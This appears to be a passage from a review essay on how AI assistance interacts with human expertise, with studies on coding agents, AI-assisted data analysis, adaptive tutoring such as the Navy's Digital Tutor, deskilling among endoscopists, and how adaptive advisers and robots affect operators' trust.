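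Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more in longer tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It counted a session as a verified success if there was solid evidence, such as passing tests, that the person achieved their goal. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people at intermediate level or above in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

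A "novice" in this analysis was someone unfamiliar with the problem, even if they were an experienced programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows what a script must check can therefore direct the agent well without knowing how to program. But Claude rated each person's expertise by reading the session, partly by whether it had to correct the user. A session that went badly for some other reason might have made the user look less expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

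### Work that only looks expert

Measures such as problems resolved per hour are useful only if the work is correct. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), looked more closely at whether it is. The researchers gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company a task that a US software company had used to assess job applicants. Participants had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then split them into eight experts and 12 novices based on their self-rated data science experience.

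The task's data did not record who had left the company, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute label. If they simply passed the instructions to the agent, it tended to construct the label from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label people as "leaving" if they work more than 50 hours a week and rarely meet their manager, then train a model to predict this label from working hours and meetings. The model can be almost 100% accurate just by rediscovering the rule, even though nothing in the data shows whether any of these people left.

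Of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 (seven novices and four experts) made this mistake, and none of them noticed it.

Participants who let the agent build the model completed 68% of the required work on average, while those who steered it themselves completed 27%. For validity, or how sound the analysis was, graders gave the first group 52% and the second group 62%. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, because completeness fell significantly as people kept more control, while the differences in validity were small. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference in validity between participants who understood their work well and those who did not.

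Delegating had a clearer effect on understanding. The more control participants kept, the better they could explain afterwards what they had made. One designer sent the agent only two messages, one to plan the work from the copied instructions and one to ask whether the result met the requirements. He produced a complete notebook but could answer none of the questions about it. A data scientist who worked through the problem himself answered all of the questions but completed only an eighth of the task. Expertise did not help participants who left the work to agents. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who handed everything to several agents and ran out of time to read the result.

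Non-experts have trouble judging such work because the signs of quality that anyone can see, such as working code, neat charts and a fluent explanation, are the ones an AI agent produces most easily. An accuracy of 98% in predicting resignations looks like success to a beginner, but an experienced data scientist may find it suspicious because resignations are hard to predict. Finding the error requires asking how the label was made, and the knowledge needed to think of that question would also have prevented the mistake.

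Non-experts can read an analysis carefully and still miss its errors. One designer kept going through the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Ma and colleagues also had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the errors that were visible in the text itself, but almost nobody caught errors that required checking a statement against the numbers. No one noticed, for example, that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. The two participants who asked the agent to check its own work submitted complete notebooks but still missed the circular label.

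People who can't judge a draft can also make a good one worse. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen employees of IG, a British online financial services company, an AI tool for planning and then writing an article. The study had 78 participants, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*. They were web analysts who wrote such articles regularly, marketing specialists, and technologists (data scientists and software developers). Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that, with AI, all three groups wrote about equally good outlines. They also report that the marketing specialists' articles matched the analysts', but the technologists' articles did not.

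The technologists had cut sales language, shortened the text and removed calls to action because they preferred plain technical writing. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference in the outlines does not prove that they were equal. The interviews do explain why the technologists failed with the articles. A newcomer can check an outline against its template, but only someone familiar with the work can judge the many small choices about tone and emphasis in a finished article.

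HeartFocus avoids much of this difficulty because it checks the quality of clips as well as giving directions. Cardiologists agreed that 99.7% of the clips the program recorded automatically were good enough. Only 40.5% of the clips that nurses recorded manually were good enough, but the nurses probably did this mostly when the program had found nothing suitable, so these were harder cases. Still, a beginner is much safer with a system that checks quality reliably than with one that leaves all the checking to the user.

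### Where the expertise comes from

None of these studies isolates the effect of adapting to one person's past use. HeartFocus responds to the image on the screen, TaskLens to the description of a task, and the assistants to the instructions they receive. The customer-support assistant drew on past work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it spread the methods of the company's best agents to everyone else. Neither their study nor the trials of the SARI robot arm compared help based on a person's own history with the same help based on someone else's.

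A beginner's history could help the system decide which knowledge to offer, how much to explain and when to make the person stop and check. As with SARI, though, it can't supply an expert's methods.

Ma and colleagues propose such a system. The experts in their study often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while the novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted what came back. An agent could detect such behaviour and point out the decisions a novice was skipping. It would have to respond to the person's habits without simply following them. An agent that adapted only to the preference for delegating shown by the designer who sent two messages would ask him even fewer questions, when he needed smaller steps and compulsory checks. Ma and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether such support would help people work or learn better.

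## How adaptive training works, and what skill remains without help

Software can shorten training by doing the difficult part of the work, so that nobody has to learn it, or by teaching the skill faster. The sergeant who commanded a Black Hawk after less than an hour's training did not learn to fly, because the autopilot did the flying. The US Navy's Digital Tutor, a computer course for IT technicians, aimed to give recruits in 16 weeks the skill that others had built up over years at sea. Both approaches can produce good results while the software is available, so a researcher has to test people without it to tell the two apart.

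### The teaching loop

In adaptive training, software repeatedly estimates what the learner can do, sets a task slightly beyond that, helps with it, and reduces the help as the learner improves. Educators call this temporary help scaffolding and its gradual removal fading. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help the zone of proximal development. Training tasks should fall within this zone, because learners gain little from easier tasks and can't complete harder ones even with help.

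Bayesian knowledge tracing is a common way to estimate what someone knows. After each answer, it updates the probability that the learner has mastered a skill. Suppose the probability is 50%, people who have mastered the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and everyone else guesses correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%.

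A correct answer is much weaker evidence of skill when the learner had help. If a strong hint lets 80% of people without the skill answer correctly, a correct answer raises the probability that the learner has the skill only from 50% to 53%. Software that did not account for its hints would move learners on too soon. A robot arm's control software makes a similar error when it treats the arm's own movements as evidence of what the user wants.

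In shared autonomy, fading can be as simple as lowering the arbitration weight, the machine's share of control. A teacher might start it at 0.8 and reduce it to 0.5, 0.2 and finally 0, raising it again after a bad run. The learner fails if the weight falls too quickly, but if it falls too slowly, the machine largely does the task for most of the practice.

### Finding the skill a learner is ready for

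Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, used shared control to choose which skill a student should practise next, because a beginner's weakest skill isn't always the best choice. Their system, Z-COACH, taught people to drive fast around a simulated two-mile racetrack. The student first drove alone and then with software that shared control of the steering, throttle and brake. Z-COACH compared the two drives and picked the skill that had improved most with help.

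The software divides the track into sections and estimates how much each section depends on each skill. The score for a skill is

readiness = sum over all sections of (section's dependence on the skill) × (score with help − score alone)

Suppose the track has one bend and one straight. The bend depends 80% on steering and 20% on throttle, and the straight 10% on steering and 90% on throttle. A student scores 40 on the bend alone and 50 with help, and 55 on the straight alone and 85 with help. Weighting these gains by each skill's share gives steering 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 11 and throttle 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Z-COACH would therefore choose throttle, whereas a coach who always started with the weakest part of the track would choose the bend, and so steering.

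To check these choices, the researchers hired a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 students and rank the skills each should work on. Half the students had received strong help (an arbitration weight of 0.8) and half had received weak help (0.05). For students who had strong help, Z-COACH agreed with the coach more than 90% of the time. It was significantly less accurate when the researchers used only the drives students did without help.

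This result is promising, but it comes from only ten students with strong help. The task was also easier than choosing among three skills, because the coach put braking first for just two of the 20 students. At a weight of 0.8, the machine does most of the driving, so a section can improve even if the student does nothing differently. The comparison with the coach suggests the score is useful, but it doesn't separate the student's response to the help from the direct effect of the help.

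Another 30 students then practised for five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise alone or with Z-COACH, which gave the student full control of the chosen skill and kept its own weight at 0.8 on the other two. For example, a student learning to use the throttle had full control of it while the software did most of the steering and braking. Finally, everyone drove three times without help.

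The students coached by Z-COACH cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for those who practised alone. They also crossed the lane lines or left the track 33.5 fewer times, compared with a drop of 3.4 for the others, and drove significantly more smoothly. Their rate of completed laps rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 7 for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

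These are gains in unassisted skill, but the test came straight after practice, so it can't show how long they last. The study also had no group that practised a randomly chosen skill in the same way. Practising one control in isolation may help whichever control is chosen, in which case the personal diagnosis added little.

Students rated the coaching as more challenging than the strong help they had received earlier, but no more or less helpful. One student who had practised steering didn't feel "better when doing it" but was sure they had improved afterwards. A system that adjusted its help to please the student might have removed the difficulty that made the practice work.

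### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed the Digital Tutor to do this kind of teaching over a whole course. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how it worked and how well its graduates did.

The developers used recordings of human tutors to design the software. They auditioned IT experts by having each teach a student for half an hour, chose 24, and recorded them teaching a 16-week course, mostly one to one. This stage took about half the project's budget.

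Students of the Digital Tutor repaired faults in the same software that ships use. One part of the program followed their actions and estimated what they understood. A second part chose the next problem to fill gaps in their understanding, and a third discussed the work with them in writing. The tutor asked students to explain their answers, right or wrong, and rarely gave a solution or a direct hint. When it could not handle a conversation, it called a human instructor.

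Every student spent about a week on each topic. Students who reached the target early got harder problems, some with little or no tutoring, so help faded most quickly for the fastest learners.

In 2012, evaluators compared 12 graduates of the course with two other groups of 12. One group had just finished a 35-week classroom course. The others were technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whose commanders had picked them as especially capable. Nobody had the tutor's help during the tests. For two and a half days, teams of three worked on faults from a database of 20,000 that technicians at sea had been unable to fix themselves. They also did a security exercise and, in teams of six, built a network. Each person took a knowledge test and had an interview with senior technicians.

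| Measure | Digital Tutor | Experienced technicians | Classroom course | Effect size, Digital Tutor against experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 52 of 100 | 33 of 87 | 4.19 (total score) |
| Harmful changes left behind, per fault | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.85 |
| Unnecessary steps, per fault | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.40 | 2.26 |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 272 | 132 | 164 | 3.11 |
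| Interview, out of 5 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1.07 |
| Network design, out of 5 | 3.89 | 2.73 | 1.71 | 0.33 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 69% | 45% | −0.97 |

The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the table, a positive effect size means the Digital Tutor's graduates did better. The 4.19 is more than five times the 0.8 that researchers often call large, but it compares four teams with four teams. Team scores vary less than individual scores because strong and weak members average out, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect size. The knowledge test, which people took individually, still had an effect size of 3.11.

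The Digital Tutor's graduates and the experienced technicians did not differ significantly in their results for network design and security. The three groups also did not differ significantly overall in harmful changes.

The comparison favoured the new graduates in some ways. They had just spent 16 weeks studying the full range of subjects, while technicians on large ships often specialise, and Fletcher and Morrison say this probably hurt the experienced group on the knowledge test. This objection is weaker for the troubleshooting result, because those faults came from real ships. But the evaluators had used the same database in earlier rounds, so the developers could have known what kind of problem to expect. Fletcher and Morrison also acknowledge that the groups were small and that they had to rely on the Navy's judgement of who was an expert.

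The evaluation supports the claim that recruits can learn to troubleshoot at an expert level in months. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to each student, because the Digital Tutor's students also spent their days solving problems, while the classroom course was mainly lectures with some laboratory work. A fixed series of equally good problems might have produced part of the gain.

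The security exercise was the only one in which the graduates did worse than the experienced technicians and no better than the classroom group. This may be because the expert who was supposed to teach security left shortly after the human-taught course began, and much of the security teaching consisted of lectures. The software did about as well as the human tutors it copied. Its graduates averaged 158 points on two parts of the knowledge test, and an earlier class with human tutors averaged 144, a difference that was not significant.

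In a later project, 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed, took a version of the course that prepared them for civilian jobs. Six months after graduation, all but one of those who looked for IT work had found it. However, Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, finds the published details of the system's design too sparse for others to build on.

### Moving to a harder interface in steps

Removing help also changes the interface, and a change of interface can make people perform worse for a while, even when the new one is better. Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2014) studied this setback in *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change*, using a game in which people steered a ball through mazes.

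The simplest controls were the arrow keys, which moved the ball 20 pixels per press. The most powerful controls required a sequence of four unrelated letters for each direction but moved the ball 120 pixels, or 30 per press. An intermediate version used two letters followed by an arrow key and moved the ball 80 pixels, or about 27 per press. Its two letters were the first two of the longer sequence.

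People who switched directly from the arrow keys to the four-letter sequences at first took much longer to finish a maze. After 20 mazes, they were faster than they had been with the arrow keys. Another group spent those 20 mazes on the intermediate controls. They had only a small setback at each change, and then did at least as well with the four-letter sequences as the people who had already practised them for 20 mazes.

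In each round, another group tried both the arrow keys and the four-letter sequences, then chose one for a timed maze. It took about ten rounds for 80% of them to choose the faster option. Rosman and colleagues suggest that impatient users would give up on a good interface before then, although no one in the experiment could abandon it permanently.

The study was small, with four people in each of its two baseline groups, and everyone changed controls on a fixed schedule. An adaptive version would change each person's controls when they were ready. The intermediate controls probably worked because they taught part of the final sequence. A simplified menu that put commands in different places from the full menu would teach people less about using the full one. For the same reason, practice with help should resemble the task as the learner will eventually do it alone.

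### When help starts to get in the way

Support that helps a beginner can hinder someone more skilled, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Step-by-step instructions save a beginner from having to search for a method. A more skilled person already has one, but must still read the instructions, compare them with what they were about to do and resolve any differences, which uses up attention.

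In a hypothetical example, a beginner takes 60 seconds to do a task alone and 30 seconds by following instructions. After a month of practice, the same person could do it alone in 10 seconds, but still takes 20 with the instructions because of the reading. A system that kept giving detailed help because the person preferred it in the first week would now slow them down.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, observed part of this pattern in hospitals. Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, used an AI that draws a box around possible polyps (growths that may need removing). The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI and in 39.5% while using it. The rate for the six experienced doctors did not change significantly (28.3%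 before and 26.7% with the AI). Some doctors found the system's sound signal disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring.

So the AI stopped being useful to people with more experience, though the figures don't show that it harmed them. Help can also come too early, as with the heart-scanning program that improved the images of more experienced doctors but not those of novices. An adaptive system therefore has to allow for both cases and keep its estimate of the person's skill up to date.

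### What students lose when the help ends

The Wharton study mentioned earlier, in which students did worse in exams after practising with AI, also tested whether a different kind of help would avoid this (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025).

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. The table sets the results of students who practised without AI at 100, using figures from KQED's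 *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | About 100 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and so did worse without it. Withholding answers, as the tutor version did, largely removed the harm. But the tutor did not make students better at mathematics, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems with it. A school that judged the tutor by those practice results would have expected a large improvement.

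Because the students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that unrestricted help reduced what they learned. But four sessions are too few to show whether students would learn to use a chatbot better, and the result may not apply to models newer than the 2023 one tested. The tutor version did not gradually withdraw its help the way the Digital Tutor did, so its failure to improve test scores is weak evidence about tutoring that does.

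*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, is consistent with the case for restricting answers. Its AI could not answer for the students and focused on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that this kind of design can help students regulate their own learning. Because self-regulation is a different outcome from a mathematics score, the study does not replicate the Turkish one.

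### Endoscopists on days without AI

The Turkish students missed a chance to learn, whereas deskilling means getting worse at something one could already do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling among 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared this share in the three months before the AI arrived with the share on AI-free days in the three months after.

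This share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when using such a system.

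The Polish study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the time may have affected its results. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

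On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but lower than before the AI was introduced, though the difference from the earlier rate was not significant. The doctors may have lost some skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, which suggests that any loss of skill mainly affected the detection of less serious growths.

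If the loss of skill is real, it also affects how to interpret trials of the AI. A trial in which the same doctors work with and without AI on different days would find a benefit of 2.9 percentage points (25.3% with AI, 22.4% without). But 25.3% was no improvement on the doctors' earlier performance.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues provides a partial check, because it continued after the doctors had stopped using the AI. The less experienced doctors then found polyps of at least 5 mm in 36.3% of patients, compared with 31.9% at the start. The change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients, so these doctors showed no lasting gain in skill from the AI and no measurable loss. By then they had gained an average of 17 months' experience, which could have hidden a small loss. Some also did few examinations in this last phase.

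The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% before the AI to 27.2% after it. Given the confidence interval for this change, the final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. A large lasting loss is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a drop of up to 5 points. It also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors may be more likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian team suggests that the Polish doctors' decline may wear off once the AI is gone. That would fit both results, but patients or workload could also have caused the Polish decline. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced. Over such a long period, ordinary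 gains in experience could again have offset a loss.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss of unaided skill can be acceptable. If an AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can focus more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. The danger comes when the AI fails or misleads them and they no longer have the skill to manage without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

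Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record detection with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulations with the AI turned off. Doctors who go back to using the AI afterwards will need to keep up this practice, unlike students, whose help can be faded out completely once they have learned the task.

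## Whether adaptation and its speed change operators' trust

Operators who keep some skill of their own can check a system's help, but whether they do depends partly on how much they trust it. Adaptation could raise trust, because the help suits the operator better, or lower it, because the system keeps changing. Several experiments provide evidence on whether adaptation changes trust, but hardly any on whether its speed does. Testing the effect of speed requires comparing two systems that adapt at different rates.

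### An adviser that adopts the user's priorities

The clearest evidence that adaptation can raise trust comes from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). The study used a computer game in which a soldier searches 40 buildings, some containing gunmen. Before each search, a drone estimates the chance of a threat, and a software adviser, which the researchers call a robot, recommends whether to send for an armoured vehicle. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if he meets a gunman without it. The player makes the final decision and tries to save both health and time.

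The best advice depends on how much the player cares about each. In the researchers' simulation of the game, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 points of health and sending for the vehicle costs 10 points of time. If the player gives health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w, and the chance of a threat is p, the vehicle is worth sending for when 10wp is greater than 10(1 − w), which means

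p > (1 − w) ÷ w

A cautious player with a health weight of 0.8 should send for the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. With a weight of 0.6, the threshold is 67%, and with a weight of 0.5 the vehicle is never worth the wait. An adviser that gave health and time equal weight would therefore keep telling the cautious player to walk in unprotected, even when the drone reported a 90% chance of gunmen.

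The adviser can learn the player's weight from their choices. It starts by treating every weight as equally likely and updates the probabilities after each decision. If the player keeps sending for the vehicle when advised not to, higher health weights become more probable.

Each of 24 students played three missions, one with each version of the adviser. The first version assumed that the player shared its fixed priorities. The second learned the player's priorities and used them to predict how the player would react, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third adopted the player's priorities. Players rated their trust on a slider after every building. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier pilot of the experiment with 12 students.

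| Measure | Fixed priorities, no learning | Learned the player's priorities but kept its own | Adopted the player's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
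| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Players trusted the adviser significantly more when it adopted their priorities. When it learned their priorities but did not use them in its advice, trust hardly changed.

The share of choices that matched the advice rose from about 70% to 89% when the adviser adopted the player's priorities, but players may not have relied on it any more than before. Bhat and colleagues observe that players made very similar choices whichever adviser they had, probably because the drone's estimate usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. The match improved because the advice had moved closer to those choices. This would also explain why performance did not improve significantly, as measured by the health and time left at the end, combined according to the player's own priorities. Players did say they would be more willing to rely on the adviser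 that adopted their priorities, though their average answer was still below the midpoint of the scale.

### When a good default does as well

The fixed advisers in this experiment may have been easy to outperform. Bhat and colleagues expected most people to care more about the soldier's health than about time, so an adviser that weighed the two equally would give many players advice they disliked.

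A longer report by the same four researchers, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), covers two experiments with 54 participants in total. In one, the adviser began with an estimate of what people generally want, based on earlier players' choices, and adapting to the individual brought no apparent benefit in trust or performance. Adapting did raise trust in the other experiment, where the adviser began without such an estimate.

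This suggests that people trust advice that fits their priorities, whether the fit comes from adaptation or from a well-chosen default. A designer who already knows what most users want may gain little trust by adding adaptation. Adaptation may still increase trust among users with unusual priorities, but an average over all users can hide that gain. If adaptation raised trust by 0.3 for one person in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.03, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

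The simulations of Bhat and colleagues suggest that the fit also matters more when the stakes are high. Simulated players lost much of their trust in an adviser whose priorities differed from theirs when 70% of the buildings contained a threat, but the mismatch mattered much less when only 30% did. Even with a perfect match, trust stayed low when the player and the adviser were both extremely cautious and threats were rare, because the adviser kept sending the vehicle to empty buildings. These results depend on the researchers' assumption that people judge advice by how it turns out, and the experiments with real players did not vary the level of threat.

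Adaptation can also make help worse. In *When robot personalisation does not help*, Gao, Barendregt and colleagues (2018) had Pepper, a humanoid robot, support 24 people as they learned to solve logic puzzles. When someone seemed to be struggling, Pepper could explain the rules, offer to fill in the next step, say that the puzzle was hard, or reassure them. It used half of the participants' progress, and whether they said "thank you", to learn which kind of support to give them, and chose at random for the rest.

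Both groups solved puzzles faster after their time with the robot, by similar amounts. But people with the random robot solved the puzzles more efficiently and liked the robot better. The personalised robot had gradually settled on one kind of support, while the random one kept varying it. Someone who welcomes an explanation of the rules on the first puzzle does not need it again on the third. The study shows that software can respond correctly to a person's feedback and still give them support they like less than support chosen at random. Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the interaction and not trust, so the study does not show that personalisation made people trust the robot less.

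A longer study had a more favourable result. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, put robots in two matched primary school classrooms for two weeks, without an experimenter present. Children learned more of an unfamiliar subject with a robot that personalised its behaviour, and showed signs of accepting it more readily. However, acceptance differs from trust, and with only two classrooms, differences between the classes could explain part of the result.

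### Well-timed help and responsive robots

Two experiments from 2026 changed when or how a system offered help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people general-knowledge questions while software used their mouse movements and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, to estimate how much they were struggling. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software offered an explanation written by a language model.

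The threshold changed after every question. If someone declined help and answered correctly, it rose by 4, so the software became less likely to interrupt. If someone was not offered help and answered wrongly, it fell by 4. Other outcomes changed it by 1 or 2. Each participant also used a version that reversed these changes and one that made random changes.

| Measure | Well-timed | Reversed | Random |
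|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Offers of help, over 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Benevolence (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.08 | 3.41 |
| Dependability | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.32 |

The benevolence questions, which come from a scale for measuring trust in computers, asked whether participants believed the system would act in their interest. The well-timed version scored significantly higher than the other two on benevolence, dependability and correct answers. It did not offer help significantly more often, but people accepted its offers much more often.

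The study had no version with a fixed threshold, so it can't show that people trust adaptive timing more than fixed timing. The reversed version was probably worse than a fixed one, because when it missed someone who needed help, it raised the threshold and became even more likely to miss them on the next question. The random version is a fairer comparison, and the adaptive version differed less from it. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy in an opening block without help was only 41%, but everyone did that block first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice.

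In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) compared two versions of a small talking robot. Participants spent about 15 minutes with the robot, solving a mystery about a missing machine. The responsive version adapted to the mood and progress of the conversation, offering guidance and encouragement when someone seemed stuck or frustrated. The neutral version answered questions and occasionally said it was ready for the next one.

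Five of the 29 sessions broke down because the robot could not understand most of what the participant said. In the other 24, trust on one questionnaire averaged 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On another questionnaire, the averages were 77 and 59. Overall accuracy on the puzzles did not differ significantly, at 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one.

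The result is less certain than those gaps suggest. When Heron and Lau included all 29 sessions, the estimated effect fell to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the data were compatible with no effect. Some people also missed their appointments, and the researchers replaced them with others who were not randomly assigned.

It is also unclear why people trusted the responsive robot more. It offered encouragement in 36% of exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral one did neither. A fixed script with plenty of praise might have raised trust too. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often, in 84% of exchanges compared with 68%, so it may have earned some of the extra trust by being more useful. On the one puzzle that people could not solve without the robot, 9 of 14 succeeded with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one, though that difference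 was not significant.

The survey software adjusted over 20 questions, and the robot responded only to the conversation in progress, so neither experiment tested adaptation to a long record of someone's use.

### Easier to use but less trusted

A system can make work easier and still lose operators' trust. Assistron is a robot arm that takes spoken commands, such as "put the grape in the drawer". A general-purpose AI model moves the arm towards the object. Such models often fail at gripping and releasing objects, so when the arm is about to do either, the user steers with a joystick and the model adjusts its movements to follow.

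In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 17 novices opened a drawer and put four objects away, both with the system and with the joystick alone.

| Measure | Assistron | Joystick alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five subtasks completed | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Time | 324.5 s | 305.9 s |

Participants rated Assistron significantly higher for speed, ease of use, low workload and willingness to use it again. They rated it significantly lower for trust and on an item labelled "wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as a loss of direct control. Participants felt the task went faster with Assistron even though it took slightly longer, probably because they had to give commands or steer for only 56.5% of the time.

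Users may have been right to trust Assistron less. The model sometimes chose the wrong next step, and people had to override it. In one case, the arm had picked up a pen but could not see the cup it belonged in, and tried to drop the pen anyway. Joystick users can make their own mistakes, but they don't have to override a model. The arm also completed slightly fewer subtasks with Assistron, so the trust ratings matched its actual performance better than the speed ratings did.

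Assistron did not learn from its users, so this study is about automation in general, not personalised automation. It is still relevant because designers may take satisfaction with an adaptive system as a sign of trust. In the adviser experiment, higher trust went with lower workload and greater intended reliance. With Assistron, people found the system less work and wanted to use it again but trusted it less, so a questionnaire about ease can't replace one about trust.

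### Do people trust faster adaptation more?

*Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gao, Sibirtseva and colleagues, 2019) compared a faster learner with a slower one. Participants wore a mixed-reality headset and worked with a Pepper robot to escape a virtual maze. At three points in each run, the robot chose one of four things to say. At one point, for example, it offered one of four keys. The participant answered yes or no, and the robot updated its estimate of what that person wanted.

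The researchers randomly assigned 12 people to each version. Each participant completed four sessions of three runs and rated the statement "I perceive the robot as trustworthy" from 1 to 5 after each session.

| Session | Trust in the faster learner | Trust in the slower learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 2.67 |

(Twelve whole-number ratings can't average 3.03, so this is probably a misprint for 3.08, which fits the overall average.) Trust in the faster learner rose by one point, while trust in the slower one fell sharply after the first session and only partly recovered. Over all four sessions, trust averaged 3.44 for the faster learner and 2.75 for the slower one. The two learners differed significantly both in average trust and in how trust changed over time.

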